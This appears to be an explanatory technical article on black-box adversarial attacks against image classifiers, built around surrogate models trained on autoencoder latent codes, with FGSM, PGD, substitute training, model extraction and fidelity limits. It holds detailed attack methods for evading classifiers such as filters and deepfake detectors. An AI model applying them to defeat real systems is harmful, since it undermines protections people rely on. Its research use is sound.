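# Black-box adversarial attacks using surrogate models trained in autoencoder latent spaces

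## Background: attacking a classifier that can only be queried

In a black-box adversarial attack on an image classifier, the attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel an image without being able to inspect the classifier's weights. One common method is to train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target classifier. The attacker uses the surrogate to work out how to alter an image, then submits the altered image to the target, hoping that the attack will transfer, meaning that an image that fools the surrogate will also fool the target. Surrogates usually take pixels as input, as their targets do. A latent-space surrogate instead takes the short code produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them.

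### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still recognizes its content. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. Researchers were fooling linear spam filters this way by 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that they could use gradients to produce such inputs for neural networks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen by the attacker.

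An image is a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the altered image is x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of δ, which can be measured in more than one way. The maximum-change norm, written l∞, is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The Euclidean norm, l2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²).

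The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so n is 150,528, and sets ε at 16/255 in the maximum-change norm, about 6% of the range from dark to bright. An attack that moves every value by the full amount has a Euclidean length of 24.3. A Euclidean budget of 24.3 would also let the attacker move 592 values all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, which would exceed the maximum-change budget. Neither norm closely matches human vision, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists several perceptual measures that researchers also report.

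To find a good δ, most attacks use the classifier's loss L(x, y), a number that is high when the model gives the true label y a low probability. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to push the loss up. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

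x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by ε in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes suffice. If the model's n weights have average magnitude m, the best perturbation shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. In one example, changing pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the label that Google's GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

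Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For the maximum-change norm, Π simply clips every value to within ε of the original. Under a Euclidean budget, the usual step follows the gradient itself, divided by its length. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, which is all that separates it from an earlier iterated FGSM, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out.

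Taking more steps strengthens an attack on the model that supplies the gradients but sometimes weakens it on other models. Wang and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for single-step FGSM. When they tested the same images on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the iterated attack succeeded 36.5% of the time and the single-step attack 54.6%.

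### What the attacker can see

Both formulas need the gradient of the model under attack, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers who have minimal knowledge of the system but may be able to send it inputs. A query is an image sent to the model together with the answer received, and the type of answer varies.

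Some services return class scores, the probability that the model assigns to each label. An attacker can then change a pixel slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in the true label's score. Estimating the gradient once for one of Wang and colleagues' photographs, one value at a time, would take more than 150,000 queries, and much of the research on score-based attacks tries to reduce that number. Other services return only the winning label. The attacker then learns nothing from a query unless the label changes, so decision-based attacks have to search along the boundary between classes. An attacker who cannot query the target at all has to craft images on another model, perhaps one trained on similar data, and rely entirely on those images transferring to the target.

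Attacks that search for adversarial examples by querying the classifier need many queries, which *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of faked images, considers often infeasible in practice. According to Kurakin and colleagues, direct search takes more queries for each adversarial example, while a surrogate takes many queries to build but few to attack afterwards. Direct search may therefore suit someone who wants to get only one image past a filter.

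An attacker can also combine these levels of access. *SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023), a critical review of black-box attacks, classifies attackers by how detailed the feedback is, whether they can query interactively, and the quality and quantity of the other data they have. Suya and Hong added surrogate models to a weak query-based attack, which improved it enough to overturn the claims of the paper that had used it as a baseline.

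### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known method for training a surrogate, which it calls a "substitute", by querying the target classifier. The attacker receives only labels and has no large training set.

The attacker starts with a few seed images similar to those the target classifies, sends each one to the target, records the label, and trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues used 150 images from the test set of MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digits. In a second run they used 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After the first round, the surrogates were still inaccurate, labelling 24.86% of test digits correctly in the first run and 18.70% in the second.

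More training images have to come from somewhere, and random ones proved useless: surrogates trained on the target's answers to Gaussian noise did not learn. Papernot and colleagues instead grew new images out of the old ones, a procedure they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score of the surrogate with respect to every pixel. For each image x, the attacker takes the row for the label c that the target assigned, keeps only the signs, and steps a distance λ in that direction:

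x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ S_c(x))

Here S_c is the surrogate's score for class c, and λ was 0.1 in the main experiments. The step follows the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, because the researchers reasoned that the attacker needs more labelled points there to learn the target's behaviour. Adding the new images to the old ones doubles the set. The attacker queries the target to label the new images, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats. Six doublings turn 100 seeds into 6,400 images. To slow this growth, the researchers also tried augmenting only a random sample of 400 images in the later rounds, which reduced the total for six rounds to 2,000 queries.

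Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker knows its weights and can run FGSM on it as in the white-box case. The attacker then submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on three commercial services, each of which had automatically trained a classifier on MNIST digits that the researchers uploaded. At ε = 0.3 in the maximum-change norm, the MetaMind classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the trackpad surrogate. With a much simpler surrogate, logistic regression, the researchers reached 96.19% against Amazon and 88.94% against Google after 800 queries. The use of black-and-white digits favoured the attack, because they stay legible after a shift of nearly a third of the full brightness range, which would be obvious in a photograph. It also helped that Amazon's model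 turned out to be a logistic regression, the same type as the surrogate. The rates include digits that the targets would have misread anyway, and Amazon's model misread about 8% of the unaltered test set.

Papernot and colleagues did not need accurate surrogates. The two they used against MetaMind reached 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy on test digits, well below the target. In an experiment on German traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues wanted to copy the target's decision boundaries, and fidelity, the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same label, measures this more closely than accuracy does. They also judged that the surrogate's architecture mattered little, but across nine architectures at ε = 0.4, transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the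 three networks without convolutional layers had the lowest rates.

Transfer attacks now succeed less often than the headline rates from 2016, because defenders have learned to train on adversarial examples and because photographs and newer architectures make transfer harder. A digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 kept over 95% accuracy under transfer attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, images made with single-step FGSM on ResNet-50 fooled ViT, a vision transformer, only 11.9% of the time. The Gradient Relevance Attack, a stronger method, raised that to 46.3%. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2016, because ResNet-50 had not been trained on the outputs of the models it was used to attack.

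### Autoencoders and their codes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder E maps an image x of n numbers to a latent code z = E(x) of k numbers, with k much smaller than n, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. Training needs no labels and reduces the reconstruction error, commonly the squared difference ‖x − D(E(x))‖² averaged over many images. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the encoder learns to keep what most helps rebuild typical images, and it tends to first discard faint detail whose loss adds little to the error.

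In a plain autoencoder, nothing in the loss governs what the decoder does with a code that lies between the codes of two training images. It may produce a plausible blend or a smear. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, deals with this by making the code slightly random. For each of the k coordinates the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ, and the code is a random draw from the bell curve that they describe. The loss has two parts:

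L_VAE = E[ −log p(x | z) ] + ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

The first part is the average penalty for errors in reconstructing x from its sampled code. Under the common assumption of Gaussian pixel noise, it reduces to the squared error with a scaling factor and a constant. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's Gaussians are from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is zero when they match. It pulls the codes of different images towards the same region, where they overlap, so the decoder has to produce sensible output for the points between them. *LatentPoison* (2017), which describes an attack on autoencoders themselves, attributes its success at changing the decoder's output mainly to this smoothness, a "near-linear structure" of the latent space. The drawback is that reconstructions are blurred.

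Anyone who needs an autoencoder today can use a pretrained one. Latent diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion, generate codes and use a decoder only at the end to turn them into images, and many developers publish the autoencoder's weights along with the rest of the model. These autoencoders are usually variational, but their training gives the Kullback–Leibler term a tiny weight. It also penalizes differences between an image and its reconstruction that a trained vision network detects, and reconstructions that a second network distinguishes from real photographs. The results are far sharper than those of a classic VAE. The code is a small grid with several numbers at each position, so it preserves the rough layout of the picture.

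The first Stable Diffusion model, released in 2022, compresses a 512 × 512 colour image by a factor of 48, from 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 × 3) to a grid of 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4). Some later models keep sixteen numbers at each grid position instead of four, which gives better detail but less compression.

### Why move the surrogate

Papernot and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a target with larger inputs takes more queries to imitate, and suggested that defenders could use larger inputs to make attacks harder. They started with 100 or 150 seeds for digit images of 784 values, and 500 or 1,000 for traffic sign images of 3,072 values. But the signs also came in 43 classes instead of ten, so image size was not the only difference between the two tasks.

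An autoencoder can spare the attacker some of these queries. The encoder can be trained on unlabelled images or obtained pretrained, so it requires no queries. Only the classifier on top of it must be trained on the target's outputs, and it takes k inputs instead of n. For 512-by-512 colour images and ten classes, a logistic regression has about 7.9 million weights if its inputs are pixels and about 164,000 if they are Stable Diffusion codes. With a few thousand labels, the second problem is still badly underdetermined, but much less so. The saving is less clear for a convolutional surrogate, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its number of weights does not grow in proportion to image size. Each code also still has 16,384 values, about 21 times as many as the digit images on which 800 queries were enough.

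## What counts as a latent-space surrogate

The encoder E in a latent-space surrogate comes from an autoencoder trained on unlabelled images, and its weights stay fixed, so the attacker spends queries only on the classifier g. Given images x₁ to x_N and the answers f(x₁) to f(x_N) from the target f, training looks for the g that minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ( g(E(xᵢ)), f(xᵢ) )

where ℓ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. The whole surrogate is S(x) = g(E(x)). Like the target, it takes an image and returns a label, so the attacker can measure its fidelity by sending both the same images.

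The definition includes a decoder D, even though computing S doesn't require one. An encoder trained together with a decoder has to keep enough information about each image to reconstruct it, regardless of which classes the target uses. A decoder also lets the attacker search in the latent space and decode the result, instead of searching in pixel space by following the gradient of g back through E. The classifier g can be of any type, although FGSM and PGD need one with useful gradients, which rules out decision trees.

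### Related designs

Many attacks combine latent codes and surrogates in some other way, often under similar names. Three questions help tell them apart: what the attacker fits to the target's outputs, what the fitted model takes as input, and where the attacker searches for the perturbation.

The design most easily confused with a latent-space surrogate searches in latent space but uses a surrogate that classifies pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an image's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder until the decoded picture fools an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50. Other attacks target the autoencoder itself, so they have no classifier to imitate. In *LatentPoison*, for example, the attacker alters a code on its way to the decoder. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) replaces the surrogate classifier with a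 generative model and uses the model's learned distribution to craft an adversarial example in a single attempt.

"Surrogate model" has a different meaning in Bayesian optimization, a method for problems where the number of trials must be kept low. The surrogate there is usually a Gaussian process, which estimates a function's value at untried points and the uncertainty of each estimate, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes. In an attack, the function measures how close a perturbation of one image comes to changing the label, so the attacker has to start again for the next image, whereas a latent-space surrogate covers many images. The search space is small but need not come from an autoencoder. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), it has 972 dimensions, and an inverse Fourier transform expands each point into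 a perturbation of 150,528 pixel values. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of surrogate, starting the Gaussian process from the loss of a surrogate classifier.

An attacker can also search codes without any surrogate. The algorithm in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) draws random codes close to the code of the original image, decodes them and sends the results to the target. If no label changes, it draws again from slightly further away.

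| Design | What the attacker fits to the target's answers | What the fitted model takes as input | Where the attacker searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space surrogate | A classifier | Codes | Codes or pixels |
| Pixel surrogate attacked through a decoder | A classifier, or nothing if the surrogate is pretrained | Pixels | Codes |
| Autoencoder attacked directly | Nothing | No fitted model | Pixels or codes |
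| Generative surrogate | A model that produces images | Varies by method | The learned distribution |
| Gaussian process over a low-dimensional search space | An estimate of how well perturbations of one image work | A short description of a perturbation | The same low-dimensional space |
| Latent search with no surrogate | Nothing | No fitted model | Codes |

Several of these designs search over latent codes, so that alone does not show that a method uses a latent-space surrogate. Using both latent codes and surrogate models does not show it either. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder and several surrogate models, but it also needs a generator trained on adversarial examples from white-box attacks on other models.

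Even a classifier of the form g(E(x)) may serve another purpose. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, fit linear models to codes to predict whether a face is smiling or wearing glasses. They train these models on a dataset's own labels and use them to describe how an image has changed. They change the image using the gradients of the classifier they want to explain, which requires white-box access. But they expect linear models on codes to need far fewer training samples, which is also the main attraction of a latent-space surrogate.

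### An early ancestor

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attached a classifier to a trained encoder and used the classifier to attack the autoencoder. In their scenario, a sender transmits only codes to a receiver to save bandwidth. The attacker gives the sender an altered picture, for example of a kitten, which the receiver's decoder reconstructs as something else, such as a request for money. The attacker has a copy of the autoencoder, so the attack is white-box.

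Kos and colleagues froze the autoencoder and trained a classifier g on its codes, using the true labels of the images. They then searched for an altered image x* that minimizes

λ ‖x − x*‖ + ℓ( g(E(x*)), t )

where t is the label the attacker wants and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. The search takes place in pixels, with the gradient passing back through g and then E. For comparison, the researchers tried two attacks that do without the classifier. One makes the reconstruction of x* resemble that of another image, and the other pushes the code of x* towards a chosen code. Most of their results are for a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder trained with a second network that tries to tell its output from real images.

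On MNIST, each code had 50 numbers, and the classifier, a small network with two hidden layers, labelled 98.05% of validation digits correctly. The attack reduced its accuracy to zero for nine of the ten digits that the attacker might want it to output, and to 1.98% for the tenth. The altered images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of 0.12 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

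The decoder was harder to attack successfully. To check the results automatically, Kos and colleagues reconstructed each altered image, then encoded and classified the reconstruction. When the target was four, no reconstruction was classified as a four, whatever the original digit, and most looked like fives. When the target was zero, the success rate ranged from 28.74% for images of sixes to 89.66% for images of fives. Moving each image's latent code towards the average code of the target digit worked much better, with success rates of at least 54.22% for fours and 96.49% for zeros.

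Kos and colleagues attribute this gap to the classifier, which sometimes gave confident labels to codes for inputs far from the training data. The decoder could not turn such codes into plausible digits. The same weakness could affect a latent-space surrogate, because a code that moves into a region where g had no training examples may cross g's decision boundary without crossing the target's.

The classifier attack failed on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers whose codes had 1,024 values each, at every λ that Kos and colleagues tried. The autoencoder itself was vulnerable. When they pushed codes towards that of a chosen zero, it reconstructed 11 of the 12 images they display as zeros. They did not run the classifier attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, because faces have no natural classes. The two attacks without a classifier worked there, producing reconstructions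 that mostly resembled the face the attacker had chosen.

The classifier attack therefore has positive results only on MNIST, where it was the weakest of the three attacks. The experiments also differ from a latent-space surrogate attack in ways that matter for transfer. The classifier learned from true labels, the attack used the victim's own encoder, and there was no separate classifier for the altered images to fool.

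### Borderline cases

An attacker could try to improve fidelity by training the encoder further on the target's outputs. The queries would then have to determine the encoder's weights as well as those of g, so the result would be closer to a pixel surrogate with a narrow middle layer than to a latent-space surrogate. The original decoder would also no longer match the new codes unless the attacker trained it further too.

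In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) trained a baseline model in roughly this way, giving equal weight to reconstruction error and classification of the codes. The codes had eight numbers for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the untargeted version, moving the codes step by step towards other classes changed the predicted label of 49.40% of MNIST digits. But they used true labels and checked success with a classifier on the same encoder, so the figure does not show whether codes shaped by labels help an attack to transfer.

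*LatentPoison* includes a more direct comparison, although it too concerns an attack on an autoencoder. The researchers learned a single change to the latent code that adds a smile to a face, and removes one when reversed. They expected an autoencoder trained with smile labels to be more vulnerable than one trained without them. But with a Euclidean penalty on the change, the classifier's average confidence in the altered faces was 0.97 for added smiles and 0.96 for removed ones when the autoencoder was trained with labels, and 0.98 and 0.96 when it was trained without them.

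Labels from sources other than the target are less of a problem. A vision network trained on labelled photographs helped to train Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but this requires no queries from the attacker. The main requirement is that the target's answers do not change the encoder.

A second borderline case is an ordinary classifier cut at a middle layer. An attacker can take a pretrained ResNet-50, discard its last layer and train a new one on the target's outputs. This surrogate also has a fixed first part and a small trained second part, and it saves queries for the same reason. Guo and colleagues define latent-space attacks as attacks that manipulate a model's internal representations, which is broad enough to include this case.

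It is still a different design, because the first part is not an autoencoder's encoder. A network trained to classify can discard anything that does not help separate its classes, and it has no decoder to turn altered features back into an image. Its features may not be compressed either. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 values of a standard input into 802,816, and the network reduces them to 2,048 only near the end. An attacker could train a decoder for those 2,048 features, but it would have to fill in whatever detail the classifier had discarded.

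In the third case, the target accepts only codes. If the attacker can submit codes directly, the target is a classifier with k inputs. A surrogate trained on codes then takes the same input as the target, as in Papernot and colleagues' original method, and the attacker does not need to produce an image. The system in *LatentPoison* is close to this, since the attacker intercepts codes and needs to see only those and a classifier's output on the decoded images. However, that attacker wants the receiver to see a changed face, whereas an adversarial example should still look like the original to a person.

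If the service accepts images and encodes them internally, the attacker submits images, so a surrogate trained on the codes of those images meets the definition. An attacker who knows which public encoder the service uses would have a large advantage, because g would have to imitate only the part of the target that comes after the encoder. With a different encoder, g would also have to compensate for the differences between the two sets of codes, and it could not recover detail that its own encoder had discarded.

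### Studies of the strict design

A limited search of preprints found no study that uses a latent-space surrogate, in this strict sense, to attack an image classifier. Such studies may exist elsewhere or under another name, but the published evidence comes mainly from the related designs.

The closest match is ABELE, a method for explaining classifiers that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. It trains a decision tree on latent codes to imitate a classifier that it can only query. ABELE encodes the image to be explained and generates many codes near the result. A discriminator network trained alongside the autoencoder rejects codes that look unrealistic. ABELE decodes the rest into images, queries the classifier for their labels, and fits the tree to the pairs of codes and labels. *Explainable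 AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) builds on this procedure and aims to produce explanations more efficiently.

ABELE uses very short codes, with four numbers for MNIST, eight for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 16 for CIFAR-10. Guidotti and colleagues compared the tree's fidelity with that of LIME, an established method that fits a linear model to versions of an image with some areas hidden. The tree agreed with random forests more often than LIME did on all three datasets, while LIME was slightly more faithful to neural networks. They scored each method on images that method had generated, so the comparison is loose.

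ABELE also uses its tree to find images that the classifier labels differently. It looks for the rule that leads to another label while breaking as few of the original conditions as possible, then decodes latent vectors that satisfy that rule. In one example, a nine becomes a four when a gap opens in its upper loop. These images are meant to show what would change the classifier's decision, so they have no perturbation budget, and a person would often also see the change as a change of class.

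ABELE's tree is also trained on different data from a latent-space surrogate. ABELE pairs a code z with the classifier's output on the decoded image, f(D(z)), whereas a latent-space surrogate pairs the code of a real image with the output on that image, f(x). The two outputs would agree if reconstruction were perfect, but on CIFAR-10 test images the root-mean-square reconstruction error was 45.12, nearly 18% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. ABELE's tree also has to imitate the classifier only near one image, and each new image requires a new tree and a new set of queries.

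## Training a surrogate on compressed codes

The encoder in a latent-space surrogate stays fixed, so the attacker can encode each query image once, store the codes, and try several versions of the classifier g without querying the target again.

### From queries to a trained classifier

The attacker first needs an encoder. An attacker with many unlabelled images of the kind the target classifies, such as chest X-rays, can train an autoencoder on them, and its codes will describe how X-rays differ from one another. A pretrained encoder such as Stable Diffusion's saves that work, but its codes are longer, and many of the numbers in them may be of little use for X-rays. With a variational autoencoder, the attacker would normally use the mean that the encoder outputs rather than a random sample, so that an image always has the same code.

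The query images should resemble the target's own training images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes some experiments, tested an attack on a classifier of PathMNIST tissue images using everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image as queries. The copies reached only 37.06% accuracy when the target returned class scores and 40.15% when it returned labels. This was ordinary model extraction without an autoencoder, but a latent-space surrogate also depends on informative answers from the target. An attacker with few suitable images can generate more, for instance with Papernot and colleagues' augmentation.

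If the target returns only a label c for image x, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

ℓ = −log g_c(E(x))

where g_c is the probability that g assigns to class c. If the target returns a probability p_c for every class, g can learn to match the whole list:

ℓ = −Σ_c p_c · log g_c(E(x))

Training one model on another's probabilities is called distillation. Attackers often soften the probabilities first by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used a temperature τ of 1.5, which turns a 95/5 split between two classes into about 88/12. This gives the less likely classes more weight in training. Attackers can instead penalize the squared difference between the two models' probabilities.

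Training on scores usually gives a better surrogate than training on labels alone, because scores indicate how close an image is to the target's decision boundary. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), surrogates trained on pixels to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.51% accuracy after 5,000 queries when the classifier returned labels, and 88.8% when it returned scores.

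The best choice of g depends on the number of queries and the shape of the codes. Logistic regression has few weights and is the safest option with a few hundred labels, but it can only learn flat boundaries between classes. A network with one or two hidden layers can learn curved boundaries but needs more data. If the codes form a grid, as Stable Diffusion's do, a small convolutional network can use the layout.

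To choose between these and to estimate fidelity, the attacker sets aside some queries before training and counts how often g and the target agree on them. If the measured fidelity is 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 500 held-out images and about 7 with 100. The held-out queries also count towards the query budget.

A single fidelity score also doesn't show how much each query contributed. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries. For a latent-space surrogate, this curve can show whether more queries would still improve fidelity or whether the encoder is now limiting it.

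### Accuracy and fidelity

Many studies report only the surrogate's accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. Jagielski and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate goal from fidelity, the share of images on which the surrogate's label matches the target's. The two goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity would copy every mistake. Jagielski and colleagues argue that fidelity matters more for adversarial attacks, because more adversarial examples transfer when the two models agree.

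The two models' accuracies still limit the surrogate's fidelity. If the target is right on a share a of the test images and the surrogate on a share b, both are right, and so agree, on at least a + b − 1 of the images. Exactly one is right on at least |a − b| of them, so the models disagree on those. Fidelity therefore lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. The target that Shi and colleagues attacked was 93.92% accurate, so the fidelity of their surrogate with 81.51% accuracy was between 75.4% and 87.6%.

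Much of that agreement may have nothing to do with the queries, since two competent classifiers agree on easy images even if neither has learned from the other. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network trained on a billion Instagram images by querying it with about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A ResNet trained on the target's answers had 84.18% fidelity by a loose measure based on the top five labels. The same ResNet trained on ImageNet's own labels had 82.95% without any queries. An attacker needs a comparison like this to find out what the queries achieved.

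Fidelity also depends on which images the attacker tests. In another experiment, with surrogates trained on uncompressed pixels, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all of the target's Fashion-MNIST training images. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images but only 67.1% on adversarial examples made with FGSM on the target, and 60.2% on random pixels. Copying the target's initial weights and the order of its training images raised fidelity on the adversarial examples to only 73.6%. Fidelity on ordinary held-out queries is thus likely to overstate how well a surrogate matches the target on the altered images an attack produces, so it is worth using some test queries on altered images too.

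### When shorter codes save queries

The argument for fewer queries is clearest for a linear classifier. In the worst case, the number of labelled examples it needs to reach a given error rate grows roughly in proportion to its number of inputs. Kos and colleagues used 50-number codes for MNIST, about a sixteenth the length of the 784-pixel images, so by this estimate a linear g would need about a sixteenth as many queries.

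The actual reduction is likely to be smaller, because the 784 pixels are not independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and many pixels at the edge of a digit image are always black. A surrogate trained on pixels can exploit this redundancy with convolutional filters or a penalty on large weights.

The comparison also assumes that the target's classes are as easy to separate in the codes as in the pixels. An autoencoder is not trained to arrange its codes that way. If one class is scattered across several regions of the latent space, g needs a complicated boundary and many examples to learn it, even if the codes are short. The target itself may also be hard to imitate. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, learning methods such as gradient descent can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks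 do not have random weights, but the result shows that the difficulty can depend on more than input size.

The best evidence that unlabelled images can replace queries comes from surrogates trained on pixels. Jagielski and colleagues trained some surrogates only on images the target had labelled and others with MixMatch, which also guesses labels for unlabelled images and trains on those. The attacker had the target's training images but not their labels. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, MixMatch raised fidelity from 53.61% to 88.79%. With 4,000 queries, it raised fidelity from 87.37% to 93.99%, so its advantage fell from 35 percentage points to less than seven.

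Pretraining shows a similar pattern. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) compared surrogates in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Starting from a pretrained ResNet improved accuracy and fidelity, particularly with few queries. The best surrogate reached 76.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost matching the target's 76.52%.

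Neither experiment used an autoencoder, and in both the attacker trained the network further on the target's outputs. A latent-space surrogate has a fixed encoder, so further training cannot correct a poor choice of features. Such a surrogate should therefore help most when queries are scarce, and an attacker who can make many queries may do better with one trained on pixels.

### The ceiling on fidelity

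A fixed encoder limits fidelity even if the attacker has unlimited queries. Let T(x) be the label that the target gives to image x, and consider all the images that share a code z. The classifier g sees the same input for each of them, so it has to give them all the same label. At best, it picks the label that the target gives most often within the group, and its fidelity there is

max_c P( T(x) = c | E(x) = z )

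Averaging over all codes, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives the ceiling for the surrogate as a whole:

fidelity ≤ mean over z of [ max_c P( T(x) = c | E(x) = z ) ]

Suppose that 1,000 images share a code, and that the target labels 700 of them "cat" and 300 "dog". If g predicts "cat", it agrees with the target on 70% of the group. Predicting "dog" would give 30%, and choosing at random in a 70/30 ratio would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on average. No classifier trained on these codes can do better than 70% on this group. If such groups make up 20% of all images and the target gives a single label within every other group, the maximum overall fidelity is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%.

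A pixel surrogate has no such ceiling in principle, because the target computes its label from the pixels. Its training or architecture may still limit it, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, but a different pixel surrogate could do better. The attacker can raise a latent-space surrogate's ceiling only by changing the encoder.

In practice the limit is less sharp. Stable Diffusion codes are so long that two photographs almost never share one, so a large enough g could memorize the target's label for every query. On new images, g has to generalize from nearby training codes. If the target gives one label to 70% of the images in a small region of the latent space and another label to the rest, with no pattern that g can learn, g matches the target on at most 70% of them. More queries let g learn finer patterns, which raises the practical limit towards the theoretical one.

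The attacker can test for this problem by sending the target both an image x and its reconstruction D(E(x)). If re-encoding the reconstruction gives almost the same code as x, but the target labels the two images differently, then the target's output depends on something that the code barely records, and a smooth g will be wrong about one of them. The test requires one extra query per image and probably exaggerates the problem, because the target may misclassify a blurred reconstruction even if the blur removes nothing that distinguishes real images from one another.

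### What reconstruction training keeps

The ceiling depends on what the encoder discards, and training an autoencoder only to reconstruct images does not take the target's classes into account. The simplest case is an autoencoder with linear layers and a squared-error loss. Samuelson (2026) explains in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* that this is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions along which the images vary most. Dropping a direction adds the variance along it to the average reconstruction error, so the autoencoder drops the directions with the least variance.

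Suppose images differ in only two independent features, background brightness (variance 100) and the darkness of a small mark (variance 1). If the code has room for one number, keeping brightness leaves an error of 1 and keeping the mark leaves an error of 100, so the autoencoder keeps brightness. If the target classifies images by the mark alone, and its two labels are equally common, the codes contain no information about the label and the surrogate's fidelity cannot exceed 50%.

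Something similar can happen in photographs. The number on a speed-limit sign might occupy 20 by 20 pixels of a 512-by-512 street scene, or 0.15% of the image. Blurring the digits adds little to the total error, but a sign classifier depends on them. An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can fit more into the same code, but encoding the digits still does little to reduce a squared-error loss. The vision network used to help train Stable Diffusion's autoencoder should reduce this problem, but it may not detect the same features that the target model uses.

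In a small demonstration by Samuelson on MNIST, logistic regression on raw pixels labelled 92.42% of test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 19.69% on two-number codes from a plain autoencoder, but rose to 98.61% on two-number codes from an encoder trained with the digits' true labels. Two numbers can therefore hold nearly everything needed to tell the digits apart, but the plain autoencoder's codes either held other information or arranged the digits in a way that flat boundaries could not separate. A more flexible classifier might have recovered more from the same codes, so 19.69% is not a fidelity ceiling. Two numbers is also an extremely short code, and Kos and colleagues' classifier did far better with 50.

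### Extracting a predictor that accepts only codes

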